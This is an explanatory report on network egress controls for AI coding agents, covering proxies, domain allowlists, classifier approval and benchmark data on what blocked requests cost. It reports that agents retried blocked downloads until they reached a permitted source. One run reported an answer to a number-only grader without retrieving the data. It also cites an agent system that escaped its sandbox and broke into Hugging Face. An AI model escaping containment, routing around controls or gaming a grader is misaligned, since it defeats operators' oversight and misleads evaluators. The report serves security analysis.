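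On the user's machine, Codex has separate settings for network access and for the proxy that enforces domain rules. If a user turns on network access alone, even for a single download, commands can connect to any server. If the user turns on the proxy alone, the network stays off. With both on, commands can reach only the domains the user has allowed, and deny rules override allow rules.

Codex's web search is separate from these settings. By default, it returns results from a collection that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. The agent can look something up even when its commands have no network access, though the results may still contain prompt injection.

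For cloud tasks, OpenAI offers a preset list of about 70 domains that projects commonly need. It includes package registries, but also GitHub and the main domains of Google and Microsoft. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains may take trial and error. A broad preset saves time, but it also gives access to functions that a project may not need.

Claude Code asks the user when a command tries to reach a new host, and the answer can apply to just that session or to later ones as well. In auto mode, Claude instead attaches a list of the hosts each command needs. The classifier reviews the list together with the command, and approval opens those hosts only while the command runs. Even if the classifier misjudges what the command will do, the command can reach only the listed hosts and those the user has allowed.

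Administrators can make Claude Code refuse every host outside a fixed list. Without this setting, a session that bypasses permission checks can contact any host the user has not explicitly denied.

### Effects on ordinary work

Davidovich and colleagues recorded what their 205-domain list blocked. The agents could not stop or reconfigure the proxy, and a firewall blocked any traffic that did not go through the proxy. The network rules blocked something in 500 of the 2,051 runs that had complete records under the strictest policy, compared with 283 for the limits on administrative rights and 158 for the limits on files.

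Runs with at least one network block averaged 10.5 of them, mostly from repeated attempts, so network blocks made up about 90 percent of the 5,800 blocked actions. An administrator who counts refused connections could therefore mistake one agent's repeated attempts to find a library for separate problems.

The official solutions used 30 outside domains, 21 of which were not on the list. Network rules helped break 17 of the 32 solutions that the researchers had to replace, and were the only cause for six. But most tasks could use a substitute. In one statistics task, the proxy refused the usual package source in 31 of 36 runs, and the agents tried others until they found the software in a permitted Ubuntu repository.

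Network rules alone made only one task impossible, because it required an exact file available only from Hugging Face. Some runs still passed this task because the grader checked only for the correct number, which an agent can report without retrieving the data. In one of these runs, the model gave the number after the proxy had refused the download, perhaps from memory.

These figures describe the drawbacks of a domain list in one benchmark, and Davidovich and colleagues did not test how well it prevented leaks. Research on that question is scarce. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, only one is mainly about egress control. It tests a filter that limits the information in messages between agents to the detail the task requires. The filter greatly reduced successful attacks in simulations, but this is weak evidence about shell commands that contact arbitrary services.

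Egress control also fails if an agent can get around the controller. Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and local network, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. A stricter list of domains would not have fixed those vulnerabilities. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40 percent of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox at all, though he recruited respondents largely through his own professional and university networks.
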